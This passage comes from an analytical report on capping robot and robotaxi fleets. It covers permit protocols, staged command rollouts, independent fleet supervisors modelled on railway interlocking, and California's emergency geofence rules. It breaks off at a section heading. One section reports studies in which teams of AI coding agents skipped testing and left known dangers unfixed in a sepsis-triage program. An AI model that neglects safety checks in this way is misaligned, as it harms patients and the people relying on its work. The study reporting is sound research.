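When a robot's permit expires, the robot should lose permission to be in the zone, but the fleet manager should count its place as occupied until the robot reports that it has left or a person confirms it. If the manager counts only valid permits, it will treat a zone with ten stranded robots whose permits have expired as empty, and may admit ten more. Under this rule, a place is wasted whenever a robot leaves and loses contact before reporting it, but the manager never admits too many robots.

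The zone's capacity per hour depends on how quickly places become free. If the average robot spends 80 seconds inside and returns its permit as it leaves, ten places can serve 450 robots an hour. If places become free only after the full 150 seconds, they can serve 240.

The area where robots wait for permits needs its own limit. Neighbouring zones can also deadlock. If two zones are full and every robot in each needs to enter the other, none can move. A site can prevent this by requiring a robot to hold permits for its whole path before it sets off. This stops robots from holding one permit while waiting for another, but it leaves more places idle.

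### Timed permits in VDA 5050

VDA 5050, an interface between fleet managers and robots from different manufacturers, includes permits of this kind. The German automotive industry association (VDA) develops it with the engineering association VDMA. VDA (2026) released version 3.0 in April, the first to account for robots that plan their own paths.

The VDA specification *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) defines a "release" zone, which a robot may enter only after the fleet manager grants its request. If no answer arrives in time, the robot stays out. The fleet manager can set an expiry time for the permit and extend it later. Because messages can get lost, the fleet manager must treat a revoked permit as still in use until the robot acknowledges the change. Any error in its count of permits in use will then usually make the count too high,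 which is safer than too low.

If a robot loses its permit while inside a zone, the zone's settings determine whether it stops, continues along its path, or follows its own procedure for leaving. The default is to stop, which would strand robots after a network failure, as the 45-second permits did.

A robot set to continue after losing its connection may still get stuck in the zone, because the fleet manager releases its route in stretches and the robot drives only to the end of the last released stretch, then waits there. The fleet manager should therefore release the route to a point beyond the zone before it grants the permit. A person could free a stranded robot by remote control, but Wagner, Toenning and colleagues point out in *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050* that the interface has no built-in support for this and that suppliers typically add their own.

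VDA 5050 also has "blocked" zones, which no robot may enter. A robot inside one must stop and report a critical error. If a site manager blocks a corridor because of a fire while eight robots are in it, all eight stop in a corridor that firefighters may need. It is safer to send the robots out and block the corridor once it is empty. The interface allows this because a new set of zones has no effect until the fleet manager activates it with a separate command.

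A release zone in VDA 5050 has no setting for the maximum number of robots, so the fleet manager has to count permits to enforce a limit. The specification doesn't cover traffic logic or safety requirements, so a site could comply with it whether it limits a zone to ten robots or sets no limit.

### Shared schedules in Open-RMF

Open-RMF, the traffic software from the Singapore library trial, coordinates fleets by comparing their plans. According to the *RMF Core Overview* from OSRF, the foundation behind the software, each fleet manager reports its robots' intended routes to a shared schedule. When the schedule detects a conflict, the fleet managers propose alternatives and a separate program, called the judge, chooses one. By default, the judge minimises total delay and treats all robots equally, according to OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A site can substitute a judge that favours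 emergency tasks.

Open-RMF can direct the paths of some fleets but can only pause or resume others. Read-only fleets report their movements but take no instructions from it. OSRF permits at most one read-only fleet in a shared space, because two fleets that cannot adjust to each other would make deadlock almost impossible to avoid.

Comparing routes in the schedule does not solve the problem of robots converging on one place. In *RMF Traffic occasionally fails to manage multiple robots* (2022), a developer explained that the software was not expected to negotiate successfully between robots that need to be at the same destination at the same time. No set of routes can get them all there at once, so something other than traffic negotiation, such as the reservation system with parking spots, has to determine which robot goes first.

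Negotiation can also become harder as robots are added. A user reported in *High CPU Utilization During Negotiation Phase in Open-RMF* that all the robots in a simulated fleet stopped after the fleet was given ten delivery tasks. The advice in reply was to use one-way lanes, or a more advanced planner if robots had to travel both ways.

The Robot Report explains that Open-RMF offers mutex groups for tight spaces. A mutex group is a set of lanes and waypoints that only one robot can lock at a time, in effect a zone with one permit. *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns* (2025) is a discussion of robots that kept following conflicting plans after a negotiation failed. In one reply, a participant recommends mutex groups for hazardous areas and negotiation elsewhere, because admitting robots one at a time has notable disadvantages.

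The lock itself can fail. The user techmanjeet reported in *Mutex group is accquired by other robot* that a second robot had obtained a lock while the first still held it. One user's report doesn't establish how common such faults are, but it is a good reason to compare the number of permits with the number of robots actually in a zone.

### Count rules for city streets

On public roads, the body that sets a limit usually does not run the robots. The Mobility Data Specification, or MDS, is a common format in which cities send rules to operators and receive data about their vehicles. POLIS's *Technical Tutorial* (2026), from a European network of cities and regions, reports that more than 200 providers use it in over 1,200 cities. Open Mobility Foundation's *Real Time Policy Improvements* (2025), from the city-led organisation that maintains MDS, counted only 67 places that use it to publish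 rules. Cities first used MDS widely for scooters and bicycles, and version 2.0 added passenger services and delivery robots, according to Open Mobility Foundation's *Recent Releases of mobility-data-specification* (2025).

The Policy part of the Open Mobility Foundation's *Mobility Data Specification* (MDS) includes count rules, which set a minimum and maximum number of vehicles in an area. An example in the version 1 document sets a minimum of 500 and a maximum of 3,000 scooters within a city's boundaries. A rule can be limited to certain hours or to vehicles in a certain state, such as those out of service.

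An operator can check whether it is within a cap that applies only to it. It cannot check a cap that all companies share, such as 1,000 extra scooters near a stadium, because it does not have its competitors' vehicle counts. The city can publish the current total, but two companies could each add vehicles based on the same total and together exceed the cap, like the two robots that reached the bridge at once. To prevent this, the city would have to issue permits.

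Count rules in version 1 are also too slow for emergencies. A rule cannot take effect until at least 20 minutes after the city publishes it, and operators might check for new rules only once a day. In the earlier example of 800 cars in a blackout, most of the queue for help formed within 15 minutes. The Open Mobility Foundation's *Release 2.1.0* (2026) lists better support for real-time emergency rules among the next version's features. According to Schnuerle's *Agenda May 7* (2026), the foundation's board was still reviewing that version in May.

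Some cities have begun using MDS for robotaxis. Los Angeles used it to mark out the area of CicLAvia, an event that closes streets to cars. Seattle designed a pilot programme around emergency geofences, areas that robots should leave or stay out of during an incident. The Seattle Department of Transportation's *Seattle keeps emergency scenes clear by alerting smart vehicles of incidents* describes how the 911 dispatch system flags a location based on the type of emergency and the vehicles responding. The city then shares the zone with connected fleets in near real time. Operators still have to build this information into their routing.

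### Sending a command in stages

A limit on how many robots one command can reach is probably the easiest to enforce, because every command passes through the operator's software. In a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, the operator might send a new instruction to 40 cars, then 400, then the rest, pausing after each step to check for problems.

The chance of catching a fault depends on how often it appears. If it affects a share $p$ of the cars during the pause, a stage of $n$ cars reveals at least one case with probability

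$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A fault that affects 5% of cars has an 87% chance of appearing in at least one of 40 cars. A fault that affects 1% has a 33% chance of appearing among 40 cars and a 98% chance among 400.

Small stages can miss problems that appear only when many cars update at once. Suppose every car restarts after an update and reconnects to a server that can handle 1,000 cars at a time. The update reaches 40 cars and then a total of 400 without trouble, but the remaining 3,600 overload the server. Extra stages at 25%, 50% and 75% of the fleet would keep each group within the server's capacity. Small stages can also miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as a power cut.

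The 40 cars should also be far apart. If the operator picks them at random from the whole fleet, about 12 will be in the San Francisco area. If they are all in one neighbourhood, a bad command could stop about as many cars there as were stuck at the July fireworks.

According to one unconfirmed account, the Wuhan cars stopped because engineers ordered them to. If so, sending the order in stages might have limited the stoppage. A first stage of 1% would have reached about ten cars in a fleet of 1,000.

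Urgent safety stops need an exception to staged rollout. A robot that detects a person in its path must stop immediately. An operator that discovers a dangerous fault also has to reach every car quickly, because a 1% stage would leave 99% of the fleet driving with the fault. But the command can tell the cars to take no more passengers and park at the nearest suitable place, instead of stopping where they are. Waymo similarly told its cars to pull over and park during the San Francisco blackout, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

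Whether cars with a fault should stop immediately or first drive to a parking place depends on how often the fault causes serious crashes. If 1,000 cars each need ten minutes to park, they drive a total of 167 hours. A fault that causes one serious crash in every 100,000 hours of driving would cause about 0.002 crashes in that time, which is a small risk compared with blocking roads across a city. If the fault causes a serious crash every 100 hours, about 1.7 crashes would be expected, and the cars should stop immediately.

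### Deriving a limit from the number of assistants

Remote assistance gives one basis for limiting the number of cars in an area. Suppose $S$ assistants each take $h$ hours to answer a request, and each car sends $r$ requests an hour in the worst event the operator plans for. If the assistants should be busy for no more than a share $u$ of their time, the number of cars should not exceed

$$N = \frac{uS}{hr}.$$

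With 20 assistants, 30 seconds per request and $u$ at 80%, the limit is 960 cars if each sends two requests an hour and 192 if each sends ten. The fleet of 800 in the blackout example would be within the limit on an ordinary day but more than four times the limit during the blackout.

The operator can use the number of open requests as a warning that the limit is too high. If each answer takes 30 seconds and each assistant has four open requests, a new request waits about two minutes. In the example, the fleet reaches that level less than a minute after the surge begins, so software would have to respond, for instance by refusing new trips into the area.

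Some of the figures for a real calculation are public. If each answer took 30 seconds and assistants were busy 80% of the time, Waymo's 70 or so assistants could handle 2.2 requests an hour from each of the 3,000 cars it had in February 2026. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the 70 include a team in the United States that deals with emergency responders and the aftermath of collisions. Waymo does not give that team's size, so the limit for those tasks could be much lower.

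The request rate is still unknown because none of the seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned would disclose it. Most did disclose their connection delays, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, found one-way averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Such delays matter for steering a car remotely, but they are tiny compared with a 14-minute queue for an answer.

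Several of the companies also said that their cars often pull over or otherwise enter a minimal risk condition when they cannot communicate with an assistant in time. If cars respond to a long queue as they do to a lost connection, an overload could stop more cars. The limit on open requests would then have to take effect before the cars time out.

### Deriving a limit from emergency access

A city could instead base the limit on keeping open the roads that ambulances and fire engines need. The earlier formula for the chance that stopped cars close a road can be solved for the density of stopped cars. If cars stop at random positions, keeping that chance below 1% on a kilometre of three-lane road means allowing at most about 5 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. On a two-lane road, the limit is about 1.1 per kilometre of lane.

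If a common trigger could stop 70% of the robotaxis, as in the blackout example, the two-lane road should have no more than 1.6 robotaxis per kilometre of lane, counting both moving and stopped ones. The true limit is probably lower, because cars tend to stop at junctions and a queue can delay an ambulance long before the road is completely blocked.

One stopped car blocks a single-lane street, so the limit has to be on how long a car stays stopped rather than the number of stopped cars. In the earlier example, waiting traffic filled a block in under three minutes, so a car that stops there would have to move within about two.

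Cities mostly lack the data to apply such limits. NACTO, an association of American city transport officials, says in *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026) that city staff rarely have data on how robotaxis affect congestion. The definitions are also unsettled. While planning better support for robotaxis, the Open Mobility Foundation noted that its Mobility Data Specification needed to distinguish clearly between planned and unplanned stops. Otherwise, a count of stopped vehicles could include cars letting passengers out.

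### The cost of a cautious cap

In a crowded warehouse, a cap may cost very little. Suppose a robot alone on the floor completes 30 jobs an hour, and this falls steadily to zero as the number of robots rises to 200. The total is then

$$30N\left(1 - \frac{N}{200}\right)$$

jobs an hour, which peaks at 1,500 with 100 robots. With 150 robots it is only 1,125. A cautious cap of 80 robots gives 1,440, just 4% below the peak.

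Congestion also reduces output on real floors, though not along such a neat curve. In the simulations of *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), one of the strongest planning methods did significantly worse as robot density increased. The paper's own method performed better under heavy congestion, so the best cap depends partly on the planner and may need to change when the software changes.

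Permanently capping a robotaxi fleet at the size that is safe in the worst emergency would eliminate many rides. Waymo's 3,000 cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, or about 19 per car each day. At that rate, cutting a fleet from 800 cars to 192 would lose about 11,600 rides a day. Some of those passengers would travel with human drivers instead, who have serious crashes more often, by Waymo's figures. If the operator applied the cap only during two 12-hour emergencies a year, it would lose about 11,600 rides a year.

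A temporary cap is much cheaper, but it works only if the operator recognises the emergency early and has somewhere to send the other 608 cars. During a blackout, those cars would have to cross junctions without working traffic lights to leave. A reasonable compromise is a moderate permanent cap, with a lower one that takes effect when requests for help begin to rise.

A limit on one quantity can also make another worse. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) describes a simulation, by researchers at two University of California campuses, of 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. The cars drove 564,650 kilometres a day when they could not wait at the kerb between trips, and less when they could. If a city banned kerbside waiting to keep its kerbs clear, it would therefore have more empty robotaxis in its traffic lanes, where a common trigger could stop them.

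## What an independent fleet supervisor would need

An operator that caps the number of robots in an area usually relies on the fleet manager to count them and apply the cap. If the count is too low, the fleet manager can let in too many robots while reporting that the cap is being met. Suppose a loading bay is limited to ten robots, and a fault makes the fleet manager subtract each departing robot twice. After four departures, its count is four too low, so it lets the bay fill to 14 robots while its screen shows ten.

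A learned model can cause the same problem. If a fleet manager uses a model's traffic forecast to send robots to a junction, and then uses the same forecast to check that the junction has room, a wrong forecast will pass the check. An intruder who controls the fleet manager could do more damage by sending every robot to one street while showing staff a map of robots spread across the city.

An independent supervisor is a system or body that monitors the whole fleet and can restrict it. It is separate from the fleet manager and does not plan routes or assign work.

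### How separate it has to be

The supervisor needs its own software for counting robots and testing limits, because a copy of the fleet manager's code would repeat any miscount. Different code helps only if the data also differ. If both systems use a map that shows a locked exit as open, both will approve a delivery that blocks the last usable exit.

Robots should report their positions directly to the supervisor. The supervisor should also compare reports with measurements from outside the fleet where it can. For example, if the fleet manager reports 200 robots charging at 11 kilowatts each, the chargers' electricity meter should show about 2.2 megawatts. If it shows 3.3 megawatts, about 100 more robots are charging than reported.

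The two systems also need separate passwords and cryptographic keys, so that an account that can dispatch robots cannot raise the supervisor's limits or delete its logs. The people who run the supervisor should not report to the manager whose targets depend on completed trips, since they will sometimes have to suspend those trips on weak evidence.

A supervisor that is only partly independent of the fleet manager loses much of the benefit of separation. Suppose the fleet manager approves one dangerous assignment in every 1,000, and the supervisor misses 1% of those. If their errors are independent, one dangerous assignment in 100,000 gets through. If 5% of the fleet manager's errors come from a map that also misleads the supervisor, about one in 17,000 gets through, or six times as many.

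### What it measures and when it acts

The supervisor needs the robots' positions, a record of which ones have stopped, the load on shared resources such as chargers and remote assistants, and a copy of every command the fleet manager sends. The commands give the earliest warning, because they show where robots will be several minutes from now.

When a robot asks to enter a limited area, the supervisor can approve the request if

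$$n_{\text{inside}} + n_{\text{coming}} + n_{\text{silent}} + 1 \le C,$$

where $C$ is the area's limit and $n_{\text{silent}}$ counts robots that were near the area when they lost contact. If a bay for ten robots has six inside, two on the way and one silent robot nearby, there is room for one more. The silent robot keeps its place, as a stranded robot with an expired permit does.

Robots also stop without requesting permission, so the supervisor needs an alarm threshold for the number stopped at once. In the earlier example of 1,000 robotaxis that each make one ten-minute stop a day, about seven are stopped at any moment. If the stops are independent, the number reaches 20 about 28 times a year but reaches 25 only about once in 11 years. An alarm set at 25 would rarely be false, and it would sound within seconds in a blackout that adds 93 stopped cars a minute. Counting only stops of at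 least two minutes, as California does, would delay the alarm by two minutes.

Real stops cluster in bad weather and around large events, so an operator would have to set the threshold for imposing restrictions from its own records. The supervisor also needs a threshold for lifting them that is well below the first. If it imposed restrictions at 25 stopped cars and lifted them at 24, it could switch them on and off every few seconds.

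### Railway interlocking

Since the nineteenth century, railways have separated the people who request movements from the mechanism that permits them. An interlocking prevents signallers from setting signals and points (the movable rails that guide a train onto one track or another) for conflicting movements. The first mechanical interlocking opened in 1843 at Bricklayers Arms Junction in London. In later designs, pulling a lever in the signal box slid a steel bar into a position that blocked the levers for conflicting routes.

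Suppose lines A and B merge into line C. A dispatcher requests the route from A to C. The interlocking checks that the track is empty, that the points are set and locked for A, and that no train holds a conflicting route. Only then does the signal turn green. If the dispatcher now requests the route from B to C, nothing happens until the first train has cleared the junction. In symbols, with $R$ as the set of routes already reserved,

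$$\text{grant}(r) \iff \text{clear}(r) \wedge \text{locked}(r) \wedge \forall r' \in R:\ \neg\,\text{conflict}(r, r').$$

*Why does it fail?* (2026), a paper on checking railway interlockings mathematically, defines two routes as conflicting when different trains cannot safely use them at the same time. Its small example layout has eight routes, which make only 28 pairs. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) describes an interlocking as an elaborate form of mutual exclusion, the principle behind Open-RMF's mutex groups. The paper is part of a project at RFI, which manages Italy's rail network, and aims to verify the general rules once instead of separately for every station.

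Cancelling a train's route takes longer than refusing one. If a train is already approaching, the signal turns red at once, but the points stay locked until the train has had time to stop, so the track is still set for a train that cannot brake in time. A fleet supervisor needs the same kind of delay, because a robot may already be inside a zone when its permission ends.

In 1927, railroad dispatchers in the United States began to control long stretches of track from one desk, starting with 40 miles in Ohio. The interlocking equipment stayed beside the track. The dispatcher's machine sent it requests and displayed the results, so a mistake at the desk could delay trains but could not set conflicting routes. This separation is probably the most useful feature for robot fleets to copy, because the complicated software that plans the traffic doesn't have to be perfect if it can't give the final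 permission.

People can still defeat an interlocking by hand. On 2 April 1937, a signalman at Battersea Park in London thought his equipment was faulty, opened its case and accidentally released the lock protecting a stationary train. He then let a second train into the section, and ten people died in the collision. A fleet supervisor will produce false alarms, and staff will want to be able to override it. Requiring a second person to approve each override would make this kind of mistake less likely.

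### A second check in the dispatcher's office

Modern train control is moving from trackside equipment to office computers, which themselves need a safety checker. *Office Safety Checker for Moving Block Train Control Systems* (Rosales, Viera and Polivka, 2023) presents a design for such a checker, developed for the Federal Railroad Administration, the American rail regulator.

In one train-control design, each train may move only within a stretch of track reserved for it, and the stretch moves along with the train. The dispatcher's system sends each request to two programs, an authority manager and a safety checker. The authority manager turns the request into a reserved stretch, shortening it if it would overlap another train's. The safety checker compares the result with the original request, its own list of reserved stretches and its own copy of the track database. If everything agrees,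 the checker adds a code to the message sent to the train. The onboard computer discards any message whose code is missing or wrong.

The checker cannot create a movement itself. It must also use different methods from the authority manager, for example to detect overlaps, so that one programming error is less likely to affect both. Rosales and colleagues considered having two teams write the complete system separately and comparing the results, but decided against it because they wanted a simple safety net. Because the checker enforces only a few universal rules, every railway could use the same one and improve its own traffic planning without recertifying the checker.

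A warehouse could use this design almost unchanged for zones with strict limits. The fleet manager would propose that robot 31 enter the loading bay. The supervisor would count the robots there and add its code to the order if there was room for another. The robot would ignore any entry order without that code. But the railway version has so far only been designed and given a preliminary safety analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the long record of trackside interlockings.

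### Where trains and robotaxis differ

An interlocking treats a stopped train as safe. In *interlocking scope limit*, a post on a forum for railway data specialists, Bob Janssen (2016) points out that a dispatcher can therefore set routes that end in "total gridlock" without breaking any of the interlocking's rules. Railways leave gridlock to the traffic planning software because every function inside an interlocking must meet the strictest safety requirements, which is expensive.

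A fleet supervisor has to account for gridlock, because stopped robots are often the hazard. Janssen notes that some railways let a freight train into a tunnel only when the section beyond is clear, so that it won't have to stop inside, and asks whether this is a safety rule or a traffic rule. For a robotaxi about to enter a junction or a road with one exit, the equivalent rule is clearly a safety rule, since a car that cannot get out may block an ambulance.

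Many fleet limits, like the bridge's, also involve more than two robots at once, so a table of conflicting routes cannot express them. The supervisor has to count robots, but a counter is about as simple as a table and just as easy to test. Keeping the list of rules short is harder. Each new rule makes the supervisor more like a second fleet manager, with the same opportunities for error.

### Powers from refusing to stopping

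A supervisor should have several powers and start with the one that does the least harm if the alarm is false.

| Power | Example | Cost of using it by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse new assignments | No new trips into a district | Lost or delayed jobs |
| Slow the fleet | Release one robot a minute from a station | Queues at the station |
| Disperse robots | Send waiting cars to separate parking places | Extra traffic |
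| Stop some robots | Park the cars that have a faulty update | Lost service and perhaps a few blocked lanes |
| Stop all robots | Halt the fleet after a dangerous fault | Blocked roads across a city |

If a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis provides 19 rides per car each day, refusing new trips for ten minutes affects about 130 rides. An operator can tolerate that several times a year. A mistaken order for the whole fleet to stop could leave up to 1,000 cars stationary in traffic lanes.

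Identical robots that receive the same order to disperse may all leave by the same road. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a route-choice experiment with people and language-model agents. After a shared warning, the agents kept avoiding the less crowded road. Of the 240 people, 129 had average journeys of less than 60 minutes, but none of the agents did.

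Sending each robot a different message can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine software agents shared resources to complete up to eight jobs. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.3 when each saw a different one. But another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever the numbers were. A supervisor should therefore give each robot its own parking place or departure time instead of relying on the robots to interpret a general order differently.

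### The danger of a stop-all order

A supervisor with the power to stop every robot can cause the harm it exists to prevent. If a fault strands 300 of a city's 1,000 robotaxis, an order to stop the whole fleet strands the other 700 as well. The supervisor is also a new single point of failure, because a fault in its software or an intruder with its credentials could stop a fleet that was working properly.

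One safeguard against an intruder taking over the supervisor is to let it restrict robots but not direct them. If it can only withhold permission to start a trip or enter a zone, the intruder can leave robots idle but cannot send them all to one street. The supervisor must hold robots only where waiting is harmless, such as at a depot or a kerb. A car already in a junction should be free to finish crossing.

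Some situations require orders to moving robots, so operators should also limit how fast the supervisor can act. Suppose it can stop at most 1% of a fleet of 1,000 cars each minute. If an intruder gains control and staff cut off the supervisor after five minutes, the intruder can have stopped at most about 50 cars.

As with commands sent in stages, this limit needs an exception for real emergencies. Stopping the whole fleet at that rate would take 100 minutes, during which the cars would drive for about 830 hours in total. If a fault caused one serious crash per 100 hours of driving, about eight crashes would be expected. The operator could lift the limit when two people from different organisations approve it. If they approve it after five minutes and every car then stops, the expected number of crashes falls to about 0.8. This requires two qualified people on duty at all hours, which is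 expensive but not unusual for a safety-critical service.

The onboard safety layer must stay in force throughout. If the supervisor orders a car to clear a junction while someone is crossing in front of it, the car should wait. The supervisor's orders should pass through the same checks as the fleet manager's.

#### When the supervisor goes silent

If every robot halts when it loses contact with the supervisor, a single outage can stop the whole fleet at once. But if they all carry on as before, an intruder can remove the supervision by disconnecting the supervisor. Losing fleet data poses the same dilemma.

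What robots do after losing contact with the supervisor can depend on the activity. They should immediately stop entering zones with strict limits, because they can wait outside. Ordinary work can continue for longer. Suppose each robot may accept new jobs for a random time between 20 and 40 minutes after the supervisor's last message. A ten-minute outage then has no effect on ordinary work. If an outage lasts more than 20 minutes, about 50 robots a minute stop accepting jobs, finish their current ones and park, instead of all 1,000 doing so at once.

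Rosales and colleagues recommend a similar fallback for trains. If the safety checker fails for long, the railway should control the affected area by a simpler method, such as radio instructions, until the checker works again. They also note that their design fails safely but does not keep running after every fault, and that triplicate equipment could fix this. A single supervisor that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A system of three such supervisors, any two of which are enough, would be down for less than two minutes a year if they failed independently, but three copies of the same program on the same network would not fail independently.

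### Drone traffic management

A railway usually has one dispatcher for each stretch of line, but several drone companies may fly over the same neighbourhood. In 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in shared airspace near Dallas using a traffic management system that the industry runs.

Under ASTM F3548, the main technical standard for these systems, each operator uses a software service to plan its flights as blocks of airspace with start and end times. Before a service can register a new plan, it has to contact the other services with plans nearby and get a code for the current version of each plan. A shared directory rejects the new plan if any code is missing or out of date. The service then has to avoid overlaps, and an earlier plan normally keeps its place unless the new flight has higher priority.

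Unlike a published count, the codes can handle two companies planning flights through the same block at the same moment. The directory registers one plan first, which makes the other company's codes out of date, so that company's service has to fetch the new plan and check again. No company needs to run the others' drones or see all their business data.

However, the directory confirms only that a service has the right information, not that it interpreted that information correctly, so a service with faulty overlap-detection software could still register a conflicting plan. An interlocking is more independent in this respect because it tests for the conflict itself. Comparing blocks of airspace also does not limit totals, such as how many drones fly over one street in an hour or charge at one site.

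A service that stops responding can also hold up neighbouring services, because they cannot get its codes. The standard provides a way to mark such a service as down. Robot fleets that share a street would need a similar procedure, or one company's outage could stop its competitors from dispatching robots.

### What teams of software agents do

Two 2026 studies of AI agents provide some evidence on whether a group needs someone responsible for the whole. Neither tested robots, so their results are only suggestive for fleets.

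Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

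With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, but the difference was only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix a danger when they found one. These behaviours statistically explained 84% of the safety gap between a team and a single agent.

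Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. It worked best when combined with a written safety specification, for a gain of 32 points. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having agents review one another's work. But the lead's effect varied across the models, all from Anthropic.

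The study supports giving one party both responsibility for the whole and the power to act. It is weaker evidence that this party should be independent, because the safety lead was a team member running on the same model as the others. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command improved the results of teams that used an older model, Opus 4.1.

The second study, *Worse Together* (2026), compared one coordinator for all users with a separate agent for each user. In its 77 scenarios, the users had to share something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. The separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings, even when they could message each other.

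Late information was a major problem in the group orders and bookings. In at least 94% of cases, a user's special request had been sent to the agent that completed the order, but the agent had the message in view when completing it in only 47 to 67%. Letting only a lead agent complete the order helped no more than retrying. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of one model's failed runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% without the block.

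Like the codes in drone traffic management, this block prevents an action until the planner has current information. A lead helped in the sepsis task because nobody was checking the whole program, but could do little about orders that went through before the messages had been read. Fleets can have both problems, so a supervisor probably needs clear responsibility for the whole fleet and an automatic check that no dispatcher can skip.

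### San Francisco, Wuhan and Chicago

The three incidents described earlier would have tested different parts of this design.

| Incident | Signal | Most useful power | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco blackout | Open requests per remote assistant | Refuse new trips and park empty cars | Cars already waiting at dark junctions |
| Wuhan stoppage | Many cars stopping or going silent within minutes | Refuse a command to the whole fleet, if one was the cause | A lost connection |
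| Chicago pavement | Several planned routes along one stretch of pavement | Release robots one at a time | The routing error itself |

In San Francisco, a supervisor could probably have helped a great deal by enforcing a limit on open requests. In the earlier example of 800 cars in a blackout, the queue settles at 160 cars instead of 560 if half the cars are empty and park before the next junction. An automatic hold on new trips would also give staff time to decide what else to do.

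The supervisor could not have removed the cars that were already stuck. According to SFCTA, city officials and Waymo agree that the company relies too heavily on first responders to move stuck cars. Someone has to move a stranded car by hand, so an operator also needs enough retrieval crews.

How much a supervisor would have helped in Wuhan depends on the cause, which is unknown. If engineers sent a mistaken command, the supervisor could have made them send it in stages. If the cars lost their connection, an order from the supervisor would not have reached them unless it used a separate network. The supervisor could still have detected that a hundred cars had lost contact at once, given the police their last positions and kept other cars from setting out.

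The Chicago case is the easiest for a supervisor to handle, provided that it received the new routes before the robots left their station. A rule allowing one robot at a time on a narrow pavement would then have held the rest back, whatever caused the routing error. If each robot changed its own route after leaving, the supervisor would have had only the robots' positions and could have detected the cluster only as it formed.

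### Who should run it

An operator can act fastest because it already has the data and the communication links. Waymo told its regulator that it has incident managers on duty at all hours and more than 100 specialists on call. But suspending service immediately costs the operator money, while most of the harm from waiting falls on other people. Suspending 800 cars that each give 19 rides a day would lose about 630 rides an hour. An internal supervisor would need authority to suspend service despite that loss, without asking the people responsible for rides.

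A third party, such as a specialist supervision company, has less reason to delay. It could also total the vehicles of several competing operators without revealing each one's numbers to the others, which no single operator can do. But if the operators choose and pay it, a strict supervisor may lose customers to a lenient one. And if many fleets use the same supervisor, one bad update could restrict all of them at once. Feldman and colleagues' argument for variety applies to supervisors as much as to robots.

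A public authority has the best claim to decide how much disruption a city should accept, and it can set limits that apply to every company. But during the blackout, San Francisco's mayor had to telephone Waymo's chief executive. The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (2025) reported that the mayor wanted a direct line for such events, and that his request may have been the reason Waymo removed its cars. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed and least empowered people in this field.

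Apart from emergency geofences, the powers authorities have tend to be slow. A freeze on permits, like China's after the Wuhan stoppage, can force a company to make repairs, but it is no use in the minutes when a queue for help is forming. Giving a city direct control of the cars would be faster, but it would require technical staff around the clock and create a tempting target for intruders. Officials could also misuse it, for example to keep people from reaching a protest.

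Dividing the job between the operator and an outside body would probably work best. The operator would run the automatic checks, in a department separate from dispatch. The outside body would set the limits, receive the robots' data directly and be able to tighten a limit during an emergency. Each emergency restriction would expire after a few hours unless someone renewed it. This would let the operator make fast decisions but not relax the rules by itself.

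The outside body would also have to test the system, since a supervisor that intervenes once a year could be broken for months before anyone noticed. Smith and Matt Wansley, another legal scholar, have called for emergency planning that involves local officials and covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. The outside body could send the supervisor a simulated surge of requests and measure how long it takes to hold new trips. In another exercise, it could disconnect the supervisor from a few dozen cars in a quiet district to see whether they finish their trips and park, or instead stop in the road.

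## What regulators and standards require of fleets

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, four months after the San Francisco blackout. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to robotaxi companies, had published the first draft in 2024. The rules give officials two ways to deal with many cars at once: emergency geofences and the power to shrink a fleet. Most of the other requirements apply to individual cars.

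### Emergency geofences

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules for commercial service, requires a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving a geofence message from an emergency official. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to certify that they can do this. The official can be a dispatcher, a police officer or another first responder, and must say how long the order will last.

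The company has two minutes to order its cars to leave, but the limit doesn't cover how long they take to get out. Suppose 28 robotaxis are in an area when the message arrives, and another enters every ten seconds. If the company takes the full two minutes, 12 more cars enter, so 40 have to leave. If they share one way out and a car gets through every 15 seconds, the last one leaves ten minutes after the order, and in a traffic jam some may not get out at all.

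The DMV narrowed this duty while drafting the rules. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that commenters had objected to draft wording that went beyond AB 1777, the 2024 state law behind the geofences. Under the narrower duty, a company whose cars were trapped in traffic could argue that it had complied by sending the order on time. The press release, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still describes a stronger rule, under which cars inside the area must leave and no others may enter. It adds that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

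Cities also have to prepare. After an official asks to start sending geofence messages, a company has 30 business days (about six weeks) to explain how, so a city that first asks during an emergency may not get the instructions in time.

Geofences suit a fire or a crash, where officials know which streets they need. They would have been less useful in the December blackout, when vehicles had to cross junctions without working traffic lights to leave the area.

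### Answering emergency crews within 30 seconds

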